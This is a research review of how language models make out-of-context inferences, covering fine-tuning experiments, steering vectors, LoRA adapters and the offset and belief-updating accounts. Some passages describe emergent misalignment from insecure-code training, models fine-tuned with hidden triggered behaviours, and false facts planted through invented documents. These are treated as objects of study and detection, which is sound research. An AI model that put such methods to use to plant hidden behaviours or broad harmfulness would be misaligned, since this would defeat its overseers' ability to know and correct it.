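# How out-of-context inference works inside language models: learned offsets, belief updating and fact linking

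## What out-of-context inference is, and what needs explaining

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, on a very large and varied body of text, and developers often train it further on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) occurs when such a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, although the prompt contains neither the reasoning nor the evidence for the conclusion. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model only on the positions of unnamed places, such as "City 50337", relative to known cities. When they later asked what City 50337 was, with none of this information in the prompt, the model could answer that it was Paris. No training document had identified City 50337 as Paris, and the model answered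 without writing out any reasoning steps.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer by a co-author of much of the early work, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text available to the model when it answers. This includes answering a long sum such as 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) without writing out the steps, even though the prompt contains every number needed. The fine-tuning experiments meet a stricter condition, because the evidence is also missing from the context window. Evans concedes that one often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or memorised the answer. Researchers try to reduce this uncertainty by choosing answers that nobody is likely to have written down.

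Berglund, Stickland and colleagues first defined out-of-context inference in *Taken out of context* (2023). They contrast it with two more ordinary ways a model could come to answer an English question in German. The prompt may instruct it to, or the model may have memorised a training example with exactly this prompt and a German reply. In the out-of-context case, the model has only a statement somewhere in its training data that a certain chatbot answers in German, and it has to apply that statement to a prompt that does not mention it.

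### Deductive and inductive cases

Evans's example of the deductive kind is the question "Who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won in 1989. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Each fact very likely appears in plain words in the training data, but the two probably don't appear together.

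In the inductive kind, the conclusion is the one that best fits many examples. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally using a hidden value z. The training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ and the test questions come from two different processes that both depend on z. The questions look nothing like the documents, so the model can do well on them only if it has learned z itself. For City 50337, z is Paris, the documents give distances, and the questions are about countries and food.

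The two kinds of inference need different explanations. For two-hop answers, we need to know how the model looks up one fact and uses it to look up another, and for inductive answers, where it combines thousands of weak hints.

### Four experiments

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and described each in one line. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Narwhal reports the sentiment of the input. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families on 300 paraphrases of each description. The data contained no examples of Pangolin replying in German. At test time, they addressed an English question to Pangolin in the prompt, and the model scored a point if it replied in German. In a harder, two-hop version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", while separate training documents stated that a company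 called Latent had released Pangolin.

In the easier version, a single document contains the relevant fact, so the model has to turn a statement about behaviour into the behaviour itself. In the two-hop version, no single document is enough, because those that mention Latent never mention German and those that mention German share no keyword with the prompt. Success rates were low. Training on 300 copies of the same sentence had no effect distinguishable from noise, whereas training on paraphrases raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy over the seven tasks from about 2% to 17%. The best two-hop score was 9%, although with one prompt GPT-3 models answered in German on most inputs. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions, which was much easier than acting on them.

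Treutlein and colleagues' Locations task is the City 50337 experiment. They gave code names to five places (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per place, each stating a distance or compass direction to a known city. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not infer the answer from a nearby city, and added noise to the distances. They then asked the model for each place's country, city and local food. One example is not enough to answer these questions. For instance, a place 16,900 km from Sydney could be anywhere on a circle about 3,100 km in radius, centred on the point opposite Sydney in the North Atlantic. That circle passes through Paris and many other places. It takes several circles to identify a single point, and the model then has to connect that point with what it knows about Paris. In free-form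 answers, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time. When they had to choose a typical food from among those of neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one 57% probability on average.

The Functions task has the same structure but uses arithmetic instead of geography. The researchers chose 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as x + 14 or x divided by 3 and rounded down, and gave each a random six-letter name. The main training examples were short Python files, each showing one input and one output. A function that turns 19 into 6 could divide by 3 and round down, subtract 13, or always return 6, so one file is not enough to identify it. In the tests, the model had to define the function in Python or ordinary language, and to give the input that would produce a given output, which reverses the order of the training pairs. GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple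 functions but had trouble with the more complicated ones. To check that it was not just offering popular functions, the researchers compared each score with the probability the model gave to the same definition when asked about a different name.

The remaining design concerns a fact about the model itself. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe it as training a model on made-up scenarios with a risky and a safe option, where the target answer is always the risky one (or, for another model, always the safe one). No label shows which option is risky, and according to Evans's summary, the training data never mention risk. After training on the risky answers, the model describes itself as "risk-loving". Only a pattern over many choices supports that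 description, since a person might take a single gamble because the odds were good. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists this kind of self-description alongside emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow flawed data such as insecure code.

The risk task also differs from Locations and Functions in having no code name. The model can attach what it infers about a city to the name "City 50337", but it has no such name for a tendency to gamble. Treutlein and colleagues suspected that the names helped the models make these inferences, so they built a variant in which each training example used one of two unnamed functions. The models did poorly at identifying the pair, though better than chance, which suggests that a name helps but isn't strictly necessary.

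### The inside of the model

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the current vectors and adds its output to them, so a token's vector at any depth is the original plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, and the feed-forward layers (MLPs) between them work on each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass.

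Because layers communicate by addition, whatever one of them writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. The same goes for a vector that an experimenter adds by hand. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, exploited this. They ran a model on the prompt "Love" and on the prompt "Hate", recorded the activations (the model's intermediate values) at the same layer in both runs, and subtracted one set from the other:

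steering vector = h(Love) − h(Hate)

They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it at that layer while the model processed a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" by calling the listener beautiful. With a vector built from the word "weddings", GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings in more than 90% of completions at the best layer, compared with about 2% without the vector. The weights did not change. Steering relies on the observation that models represent many concepts, such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, as directions in the space of activations (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). One way to find such a direction is to subtract one prompt's activations from another's. Researchers can also train the vector, adjusting its numbers step by step until the model produces the outputs they want.

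Fine-tuning, by contrast, does change the weights. In its full form it adjusts all of them, which is expensive, and many of the experiments on mechanism use a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take one weight matrix W₀ that turns an input x into an output h = W₀x. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and the constant α sets the scale. B starts at zero, so the adapter does nothing before training. A square W₀ with 12,288 rows, the width of the largest GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one adapter for it has only 24,576.

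In the rank-one case, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds b multiplied by the number a·x (and by α). The input affects how much of b is added, and with which sign, but otherwise cannot change the direction. If a·x is roughly the same for every input, the adapter adds roughly the same vector every time, and is in effect a steering vector found by training. The formula does not guarantee this. An adapter of higher rank can add quite different vectors for different inputs, but we have to measure whether it does so in practice.

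### Evidence and log-odds

When people say a model "updates its beliefs", they are drawing on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For two competing hypotheses, the rule is easiest to use with odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

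Suppose a drawer holds ten coins. Nine are fair, and one lands heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and starts flipping it. The prior odds that it is the biased coin are 1 to 9. Every head multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and every tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. One head raises the probability of the biased coin from 10% to about 15%. After ten flips with eight heads, the odds are (1/9) × 1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 0.76, or a probability of 43%. After twenty flips with sixteen heads, the probability is 84%.

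Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, and for independent pieces of evidence

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + the sum of the log likelihood ratios.

In natural log odds, the coin starts at −2.20, each head adds 0.47 and each tail subtracts 0.92. Many flips together can move the total a long way even though no single flip is decisive, just as no single distance is enough to identify Paris.

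Fine-tuned models do seem to accumulate evidence. Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on individual coin flips. Telling a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance, at 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. Their models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but the probabilities they assigned to the two biases were enough to identify the training coin for 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news outlets. When the rest of the training data supported one outlet 75% of the time, the model gave that outlet's version for 92% of the chatbots for which the data had confirmed neither description. Results like these show that training examples act as evidence in a loose sense, but they do not establish that anything inside the network carries out Bayes' rule.

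### Where the inference could happen

The model prints "Paris", a conclusion that was not written in the fine-tuning data. The inference could have happened at any of three stages between the start of pretraining and this output.

Pretraining may supply much of what out-of-context inference needs. A pretrained model already has some representation of Paris, connected to its position, its country and its food. Fine-tuning would then only have to tie the code name to that representation, and everything else would follow from connections built in pretraining. The same goes for risk, which people often write about. GPT-3.5 also learned functions such as x + 883, which are probably rare in pretraining data. But that particular function need not have appeared there, because the model can already generate text about "add 883" when a prompt mentions it, so it must have some way of representing it.

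The inference may instead take place during training. Gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning, makes a small change to the weights after each batch of examples that makes the correct outputs more probable. Changes that help with the distance to Sydney but hurt with the distance to Tokyo will tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, while a change that makes the model treat City 50337 as Paris helps with all of them. On this view, the conclusion that the city is Paris builds up in the weights without any step-by-step reasoning. Evans allows for this in some inductive cases, where he describes the model as learning a way to compress its data.

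The last possibility is that the inference happens in the forward pass that produces the answer. The model might store the training facts roughly as given and combine them only when a question requires it. Evans assumes that two-hop questions work like this. For Locations, the model would have to recall a set of distances and triangulate from them in one pass, and Treutlein and colleagues have some evidence against that. They tested in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights) by putting up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt, and did not let the model write out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on Locations and did worse on Functions than it had after fine-tuning, and going from 10 examples to 200 made little or no difference. They argue that if the model could not find the city with the distances in the prompt, it is unlikely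 to have found it by recalling them from memory, so it probably learned the hidden value during fine-tuning. This argument seems reasonable, though indirect. They had picked tasks on which they expected OOCR to work and did not try to improve the prompts, and a model may handle facts in its weights differently from facts in its prompt.

These possibilities can combine. To say what people eat in City 50337, a model may use an association between Paris and its food from pretraining, a link between the code name and Paris from fine-tuning, and a forward pass that joins the two. Explanations of OOCR differ mainly in which of these they emphasize.

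In Wang and colleagues' offset account, the base model already represents the relevant concept, and fine-tuning in effect adds a steering vector towards it. Other parts of the network that use that concept then respond too, which would explain why a model trained only to make choices can also describe its preference for risk.

The belief-updating account treats training examples as evidence that shifts the model's probabilities over hidden concepts or personas. A persona is the model's representation of a kind of speaker, with traits that show across many topics. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops this idea for examples in the prompt and for steering vectors. The belief-updating account extends it to changes in the weights.

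According to the fact-linking account, models perform OOCR by retrieving and combining facts or associations stored in their weights, including those just added by fine-tuning. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same process produces both sound and false inferences, because a model will associate two concepts whether or not they are causally connected.

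## The view that fine-tuning adds a fixed direction to the model's activations

Wang and colleagues arrived at the offset account by fine-tuning an open model on the risk, Locations and Functions tasks and then looking at how its activations had changed. The account consists of two claims, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other. The first is that training finds an adapter that adds almost the same vector whatever the text, even though an adapter could respond differently to every input. The second is that this vector leads to out-of-context reasoning because it points towards a concept that the base model already represents, and the circuits (groups of components that do a job together) that already use this concept then produce the behaviour.

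### Fine-tuning a single layer

The researchers used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and attached LoRA adapters of rank 64 to its MLPs but not to its attention layers. Each MLP expands a token's vector into a longer list of hidden values, and a matrix called the down projection then turns this list back into a vector as wide as the residual stream. In one version, the researchers put adapters on all the MLP matrices in every layer. In the other, they put a single adapter on the down projection of one layer, and repeated the training with a different layer each time. The second version is much easier to study because every change in the model's behavior must start with what this one matrix adds to the residual stream.

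An adapter on a single layer was enough to produce out-of-context reasoning (OOCR). On the risk task, single-layer adapters at roughly layers 20 to 30 did as well as adapters on all layers when the model had to describe its own attitude to risk, and layer 22 worked best. For the function 3x + 2, single-layer adapters worked well throughout the early and early-middle layers, and layer 2 worked best. On the Locations task, with Tokyo as the hidden city, only layers 14 to 16 gave more than a trivial amount of OOCR, and layer 15 gave the most.

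The all-layer adapters have far more parameters than a single-layer adapter, but they almost completely failed the tests for Functions and Locations. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single-layer adapter does better because it is less prone to overfitting, which means fitting the training examples too closely to generalize well.

### The same direction on forty tokens

To find out what a single-layer adapter had learned, the researchers looked at the vector it adds. If x is the input to the adapted matrix, this vector is

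Δ(x) = (α/r)BAx,

which is the output of the matrix with the adapter minus its output without it. They computed Δ(x) for the last 20 tokens of a training example and for the last 20 tokens of a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar, which has nothing to do with any of the tasks. They left out the earliest tokens, where the vectors sometimes become unusually large.

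They then compared every pair of these 40 vectors, 780 pairs in all, by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. In all three tasks, the absolute value of the cosine was almost always close to 1. For example, an adapter trained on choices between gambles and safe options still pushed the activations along the same line when the model read about a naval chase.

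### Why the rank of the adapter matters

If the adapter had rank one, this result would tell us nothing. With r = 1, the LoRA formula reduces to a single column b multiplied by a number:

Δ(x) = α(a·x)b = s(x)b.

The input enters only through s(x), which is a single number. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the cosine between the two outputs is

s(x₁)s(x₂) / |s(x₁)s(x₂)| = ±1,

as long as neither strength is zero. A rank-one adapter on one matrix can therefore write only along one line, and this is true before any training has taken place. The open question is whether s(x) stays roughly the same from token to token. If μ is the average input, we can split the strength into two parts:

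s(x) = α(a·μ) + α(a·(x − μ)).

The first part is the same for every token and amounts to a steering vector. The second part changes with the text, and training could easily make it larger than the first. For example, an adapter with a·μ = 0 might add b when the text concerns money, subtract b when it concerns sport, and add nothing on average. A rank-one adapter acts as a fixed offset only if the first part is much larger than the second, which we can only determine by measuring.

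A rank-64 adapter has much more freedom. Its output is

Δ(x) = (α/64)[(a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (a₆₄·x)b₆₄],

and the mixture of the 64 columns can change with every input. If an adapter used 64 perpendicular directions equally and independently, two of its outputs would have an absolute cosine of only about √(2/64π), or 0.1, on average. Wang and colleagues found values near one, so training had left almost all of this freedom unused. That is a fact about what gradient descent finds on these tasks, which is why the rank-64 result says more than any number of rank-one results could.

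This result still doesn't show that the offset is constant. Taking absolute values hides the sign, so an adapter that pushed towards risk on some tokens and away from it on others would have passed the test. Preliminary experiments on the risk task with rank-4 adapters kept the sign and still gave cosines near one on almost every token, so sign changes are unlikely, at least for that task. Cosines also ignore length, so the offset could vary in size between tokens. Even a vector with a cosine of 0.95 to the main direction has a perpendicular part almost a third as long as the vector itself.

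### Replacing the adapter with a vector

A more direct test is to replace the adapter with a fixed vector. Wang and colleagues extracted these "natural" steering vectors from the trained adapters either by taking the first principal component of 20 difference vectors, the direction along which they vary most, or by scaling each of the 20 to length one and averaging them. In both cases they set the vector's strength to the adapter's average strength along that direction. On Functions, natural vectors came close to the adapter in the early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. A fixed vector therefore reproduces much of the adapter's effect, but some of that effect must come from changes in strength or from components in other directions.

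The researchers also tried to read the natural vectors with the logit lens. This method multiplies a vector by the model's final matrix, which turns the residual stream into next-token scores, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For the model trained on safe choices, the top ten at layer 22 included a Chinese word for reducing, a Kannada word for "less", and the English words "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and, with no obvious connection, "clarinet". All ten scores were 0.07 or 0.08, so no single word stood out. The researchers checked layers 20 to 29 by hand and found that the share of relevant words fell in roughly the same layers where the adapters became less effective.

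Under the logit lens, the vector for Tokyo gave "teger", "URI" and "engender", and nothing about Japan. This is only weak evidence against the account, because the logit lens shows what a vector would do if it went straight to the output, and a vector at layer 15 still has many layers to pass through. Later layers could turn a direction into "Japan" or "sushi" even if it resembled neither word beforehand. The words for caution are stronger evidence for the account, since the training data did not label any option as cautious.

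In the last step, the researchers trained vectors from scratch. They froze the whole model, started with a random vector of length one, and adjusted it by gradient descent on the same training examples. On the risk task they added the vector at the last token before the answer, and on Functions and Locations at the tokens of the code name. These vectors did as well as the adapters on the OOCR tests or better. (The match with a fixed offset is not quite exact, because Gemma rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The same vector can therefore have a slightly different effect on different tokens.)

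A fixed vector is therefore enough to produce OOCR on these tasks, but the weaker results of the natural vectors are a better guide to whether the adapters work the same way.

### The proposed explanation

Wang and colleagues propose what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis": LoRA and direct training both find a vector that moves the activations towards a concept the base model already represents, and this affects every circuit that uses the concept.

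In the risk task, the training examples reward the model only for picking the gamble. A single layer can achieve this by strengthening the model's existing representation of risk-taking, which the circuits that weigh two options depend on. The circuits that describe a person's character also depend on this representation, so the model will call itself a risk-taker even though no training example asked it to describe itself. In Locations, the training examples reward correct distances. A vector that makes the code name resemble Tokyo lets the model give those distances and also answer questions about the city's country and food. On this explanation, the surprising generalisation needs no additional reasoning after training, because the base model had already made the connections.

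The explanation depends on the base model already having the concept, and one result supports this quite directly. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes training a steering vector on a single example to make the model write malicious code. The same vector made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions in ordinary language. One example contains far too little information to teach a model what harmful behaviour is like across many topics, so most of that knowledge must have come from the base model.

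If a model uses the same representation to make choices and to describe itself, a vector should affect both at similar layers. The preliminary experiments on the risk task tested this by adding a natural vector at different layers, and it changed the model's choices and its self-descriptions at roughly the same ones. Rewording the self-description questions to leave out "you" also made little difference. This makes the model's "self-awareness" look less impressive, since the vector seems to push it towards risk whether or not the question is about the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) interprets the result more favourably. It studies whether models can detect a concept that an experimenter has injected into their activations, and suggests that this ability may share some mechanisms with self-report, because self-report sometimes persists when researchers train only a bias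 vector.

### Replication with rank-one adapters

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended these experiments to other models and two more tasks. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on risky economic decisions, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B on writing insecure code, and Gemma-2-27B on Make Me Say, a game in which the model has to get its conversation partner to say a target word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. They then asked the models about themselves, for example "Do you write secure or insecure code?", or asked them to define the word they had to get the user to say.

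They compared adapters on every layer with a single rank-one adapter on one layer's down projection. They then replaced the rank-one adapter with a vector, which was either the first principal component of the changes the adapter made or a vector trained from scratch. The scores are the share of answers that counted as self-aware.

| | Risky decisions | Insecure code | Make Me Say, "ring" | Make Me Say, "spring" |
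|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on all layers, rank 32 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| One adapter, rank 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| First principal component | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

All of a rank-one adapter's outputs are multiples of b, so the single direction that Bozoukov and colleagues present as a result follows from the adapter's design. The row for the first principal component shows how much the varying strength s(x) matters, which the algebra doesn't determine. That component is essentially b, so using it as a steering vector amounts to replacing s(x) with a constant. The scores for the game then fall by only 0.02 or 0.03, and the score for insecure code falls from 0.85 to 0.76. So the variation in strength matters a little, but most of the effect survives without it.

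The results on risky decisions are weaker evidence. All four methods score 1.00, so they can't be ranked, and several of the questions ask for a single word, which a vector could supply just by making words like "risk" more likely. Asking for a dictionary definition is a better test. In the game, one layer scores somewhat lower than adapters on all layers (0.56 against 0.68 for "spring"), which the researchers attribute to the game's greater complexity. Their tables also leave out the models' scores before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of each score is due to the training.

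They also asked whether there is a general direction for self-awareness. They trained two copies of the Qwen model, one on risky decisions and one on insecure code, and obtained three vectors from each. The cosines between the two sets ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Vectors from one task had little effect on the other, with between 10% and 22% of answers counting as self-aware. They then removed from each vector its component along a vector from the other task, which hardly changed the scores. This result was almost inevitable, because even at a cosine of −0.27 the removal leaves 96% of the vector's length.

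These results fit the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues quite well. If fine-tuning strengthens the concept of risk in one model and of insecure code in the other, there is no reason to expect similar vectors. The base model would already be able to answer questions about itself, so fine-tuning would not have to add a separate direction for that ability.

Another replication was less successful. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* used the same Qwen model and insecure code, but tested more than self-description. Single layers were fine-tuned with adapters of rank 4 and 32, and GPT-4o rated the model's answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, for harmfulness and coherence. Adapters at layers 21 and 41 made the model broadly harmful. Steering with vectors extracted from the rank-32 adapters reproduced this only in part, and the steered model had become less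 coherent by the time it was as harmful as the fine-tuned one.

The vectors also had to be amplified by a factor of 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41. If an adapter added the same vector everywhere, a factor of one should have been enough. The researchers had measured the vectors on an unrelated task, so perhaps the adapters had a much larger effect on relevant text. At layer 51, the adapter's outputs had high cosine similarity with one another, yet neither the adapter nor its vector made the model noticeably misaligned, so an adapter can add a consistent direction that has little to do with the behaviour being studied.

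The two replications may not contradict each other. A push towards one idea can make a model say that its code is insecure, but a coherent, malicious answer about ruling the world requires much more. The negative result may also be due to how the vector was extracted, since these researchers did not train one from scratch, the method that had worked best for Bozoukov and colleagues on insecure code.

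### Vectors at the code name

In the Functions and Locations tasks, Wang and colleagues added their trained vectors only where the code name appeared, so the intervention wasn't the same for every token. Something has to recognise a code name such as "City 50337" and apply the vector there, and in this experiment the researchers did that themselves.

In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 learned several functions at once, each with its own name. One fixed vector can't represent both "add 14" and "divide by 3". The model would need a separate vector for each name and a way to look up the right one, which would make fine-tuning more like teaching it new words.

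*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a way to do this deliberately. The method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary, freezes the existing parameters, and trains only the word's embedding, which is the vector the model starts from when it reads the word. The training prompts ask for the kind of answer the word names, and training adjusts the embedding until the answers have the desired property. A vector at a code name in layer 2 plays nearly the same role as this embedding.

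For these two tasks, the code names weaken the claim that fine-tuning adds a constant vector. Defenders of the account can reply that its other claim still holds, because once a code name acquires Tokyo's meaning, the connections that supply its country and food are those of the base model. They can also point to the 40-token comparison, in which even the adapters for these tasks added vectors in the same direction on the Trafalgar passage, which contains no code name. An adapter with only one code name to learn may be able to push every token slightly towards Tokyo with little harm, without having to recognise the name. This can't work for an adapter that has to keep 19 functions apart.

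### Different vectors with the same effect

For code names, the trained vectors have very low cosines with the vectors one would expect. One would expect the vector for London to be the model's average activations on "London" in many sentences minus its activations on the code name for London. Wang and colleagues call this the naive steering vector, and it works well in early layers. A trained vector for one function is no closer to the naive vector for that function than to the naive vectors for other functions. Training again with a different random seed gives a different vector, with a low cosine to the first.

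Training ends up somewhere different each time, which seems to count against the idea that it finds the model's existing concept of dividing by four.

Part of the answer may be that many vectors have the same effect. For a small vector v, the model's output scores change by about Jv, where J is the matrix of each score's sensitivity to each activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, and adding n makes no difference to the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this argument to show that a model's behaviour does not determine a unique steering vector. The paper also derives steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, by two methods in an 8B Llama model and a 3B Qwen model. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered texts differed by less than 0.27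 standard deviations in every case. However, the vectors with a cosine of −0.54 partly oppose each other, so the similarity of their results may mean that neither had much effect at the strengths used.

The training procedure may also explain why the vectors differ between runs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each run started from a random vector of length one, without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks parameters during training. Gradient descent tends to make little change to the parts of a vector that don't affect the training examples, so much of the random starting vector may have remained. Two runs would then share the useful part and differ in the rest. If each final vector had a cosine of 0.3 with the useful direction and were otherwise random, the cosine between the two would be only about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Starting every run from zero would be an easy way to test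 this explanation.

Low cosines therefore don't show that training found different concepts. But if vectors with the same effect can point in such different directions, we can infer little about what a vector represents from its direction, and the account needs evidence from later in the network. If the account is right, vectors from different seeds should lead to similar activations several layers later, and these should resemble the activations for the real city or function.

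### When self-report does not follow

If circuits for self-description already use the concept, they should respond as soon as its direction is active. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that an active direction is not always enough. They studied seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a different hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a marker. For each version, they computed a behaviour direction by subtracting the model's average activations on neutral prompts from its average activations on its fine-tuning prompts.

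Such a model tends to answer questions about its habits with stock claims about being helpful and harmless. The researchers then trained a second adapter that pulled the activations towards the behaviour direction while the model answered questions about itself. The model then reported all seven behaviours correctly, though not every time. Using a random direction instead produced no such reports. Steering the model while it answered, without training the second adapter, did not work on the one dataset where they tried it.

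So the direction does carry information that the model can put into words, as the offset account holds, but the model doesn't do so automatically. Most of these behaviours appear only with a trigger, and defenders of the account can argue that an ordinary question about the model never activates the direction. Wang and colleagues could not get self-reports from a triggered version of the risk task. The failed steering is harder to explain this way because the researchers supplied the direction, although a single dataset is weak evidence.

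### Adapters and data that allow other solutions

A fixed vector may only be the best solution available to a single layer. On Functions and Locations, Gemma showed OOCR with single-layer adapters but not with all-layer ones. GPT-3.5 had managed both tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, but its weights are closed, so outsiders can't check whether a fixed vector was responsible. Even on the risk task, where all-layer adapters worked, the 40-token comparison covered only the single-layer ones.

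From this, defenders can predict that models generalise when training finds a simple vector, and fail to when they have enough capacity to fit the examples in some other way. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a similar pattern for emergent misalignment. As the rank of the adapters on Qwen2.5 rose from 1 to 64, the rate of misaligned answers among coherent prose responses fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, and the shift along a persona direction also shrank. Full fine-tuning gave results similar to those of the high-rank adapters. The proposed explanation is that a larger adapter has enough capacity to build a local circuit for the narrow skill. If that is right, the offset account describes small adapters well but explains less about full fine-tuning. But rank alone can't explain the amount of misalignment, because in *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*,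 single-layer adapters of rank 32 generally caused more misalignment than those of rank 4, and their outputs were more nearly parallel.

The training data matter as well. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, to the same models before fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they amplified this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text similar to its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

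To test whether this offset was useful, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with those of the original model. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tested, and predictions on ordinary text better in two. This is good evidence that fixed offsets arise in narrow fine-tuning generally and that the models rely on them. The researchers suspect overfitting, because if every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time.

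Mixing in ordinary text made the offset much smaller, even at one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents, and broad chat training left little or no such offset. Many of the models had learned false facts from invented documents. Mixing weakened Llama 3.2 1B's grasp of these facts along with the offset, but Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B retained them considerably better, so these two models could keep new information without much of a fixed offset. However, the documents stated the facts outright, and a model might depend more on an offset when it has to infer the conclusion. Repeating the risk task or Locations with mixed data would show whether OOCR disappears together with the offset.

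## The view that training updates beliefs about who is speaking

The offset account describes what fine-tuning adds to a model's activations, but it explains less about why training on a narrow habit should strengthen one broad concept rather than another. Code with a security hole could come from a malicious programmer, a careless one, or a teacher preparing an exercise, and a model trained on such code could in principle become more like any of them. According to the belief-updating account, the training examples are evidence about who wrote them, and the trained model writes like the author they support.

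### From hidden topics to hidden speakers

Researchers first used this idea to explain in-context learning. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, pointed out that a document usually keeps to one subject and format. A model that predicts text therefore benefits from working out early on what kind of document it is reading. If c stands for this hidden "concept", the prediction is a weighted average over concepts:

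p(next text | prompt) = Σ p(next text | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt).

Examples in the prompt change the second factor. After a few lines that pair famous people with their nationalities, the most probable concept is a list of that kind, and the model continues the list. On this view, the examples help the model identify a task it learned in pretraining rather than teach it a new one.

Andreas (2022) applied the same reasoning to authors in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Models train on text written by people with very different knowledge and aims, and estimating what a writer believes and wants makes it easier to predict what they will write next. The training data rarely include this information explicitly, so the model has to infer it from the text.

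In both cases the evidence is in the prompt. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Joshi and colleagues (2024) extended this view to fine-tuning. They suggested that models learn a mixture of personas from pretraining, some more truthful than others. On this view, fine-tuning on one set of facts can make a model more truthful about unrelated facts by shifting it towards a truthful persona.

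### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this view into a general account of AI assistants, though they don't claim the basic idea is new. A chat assistant runs on a model that continues a dialogue between a user and a character they call the Assistant. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story.

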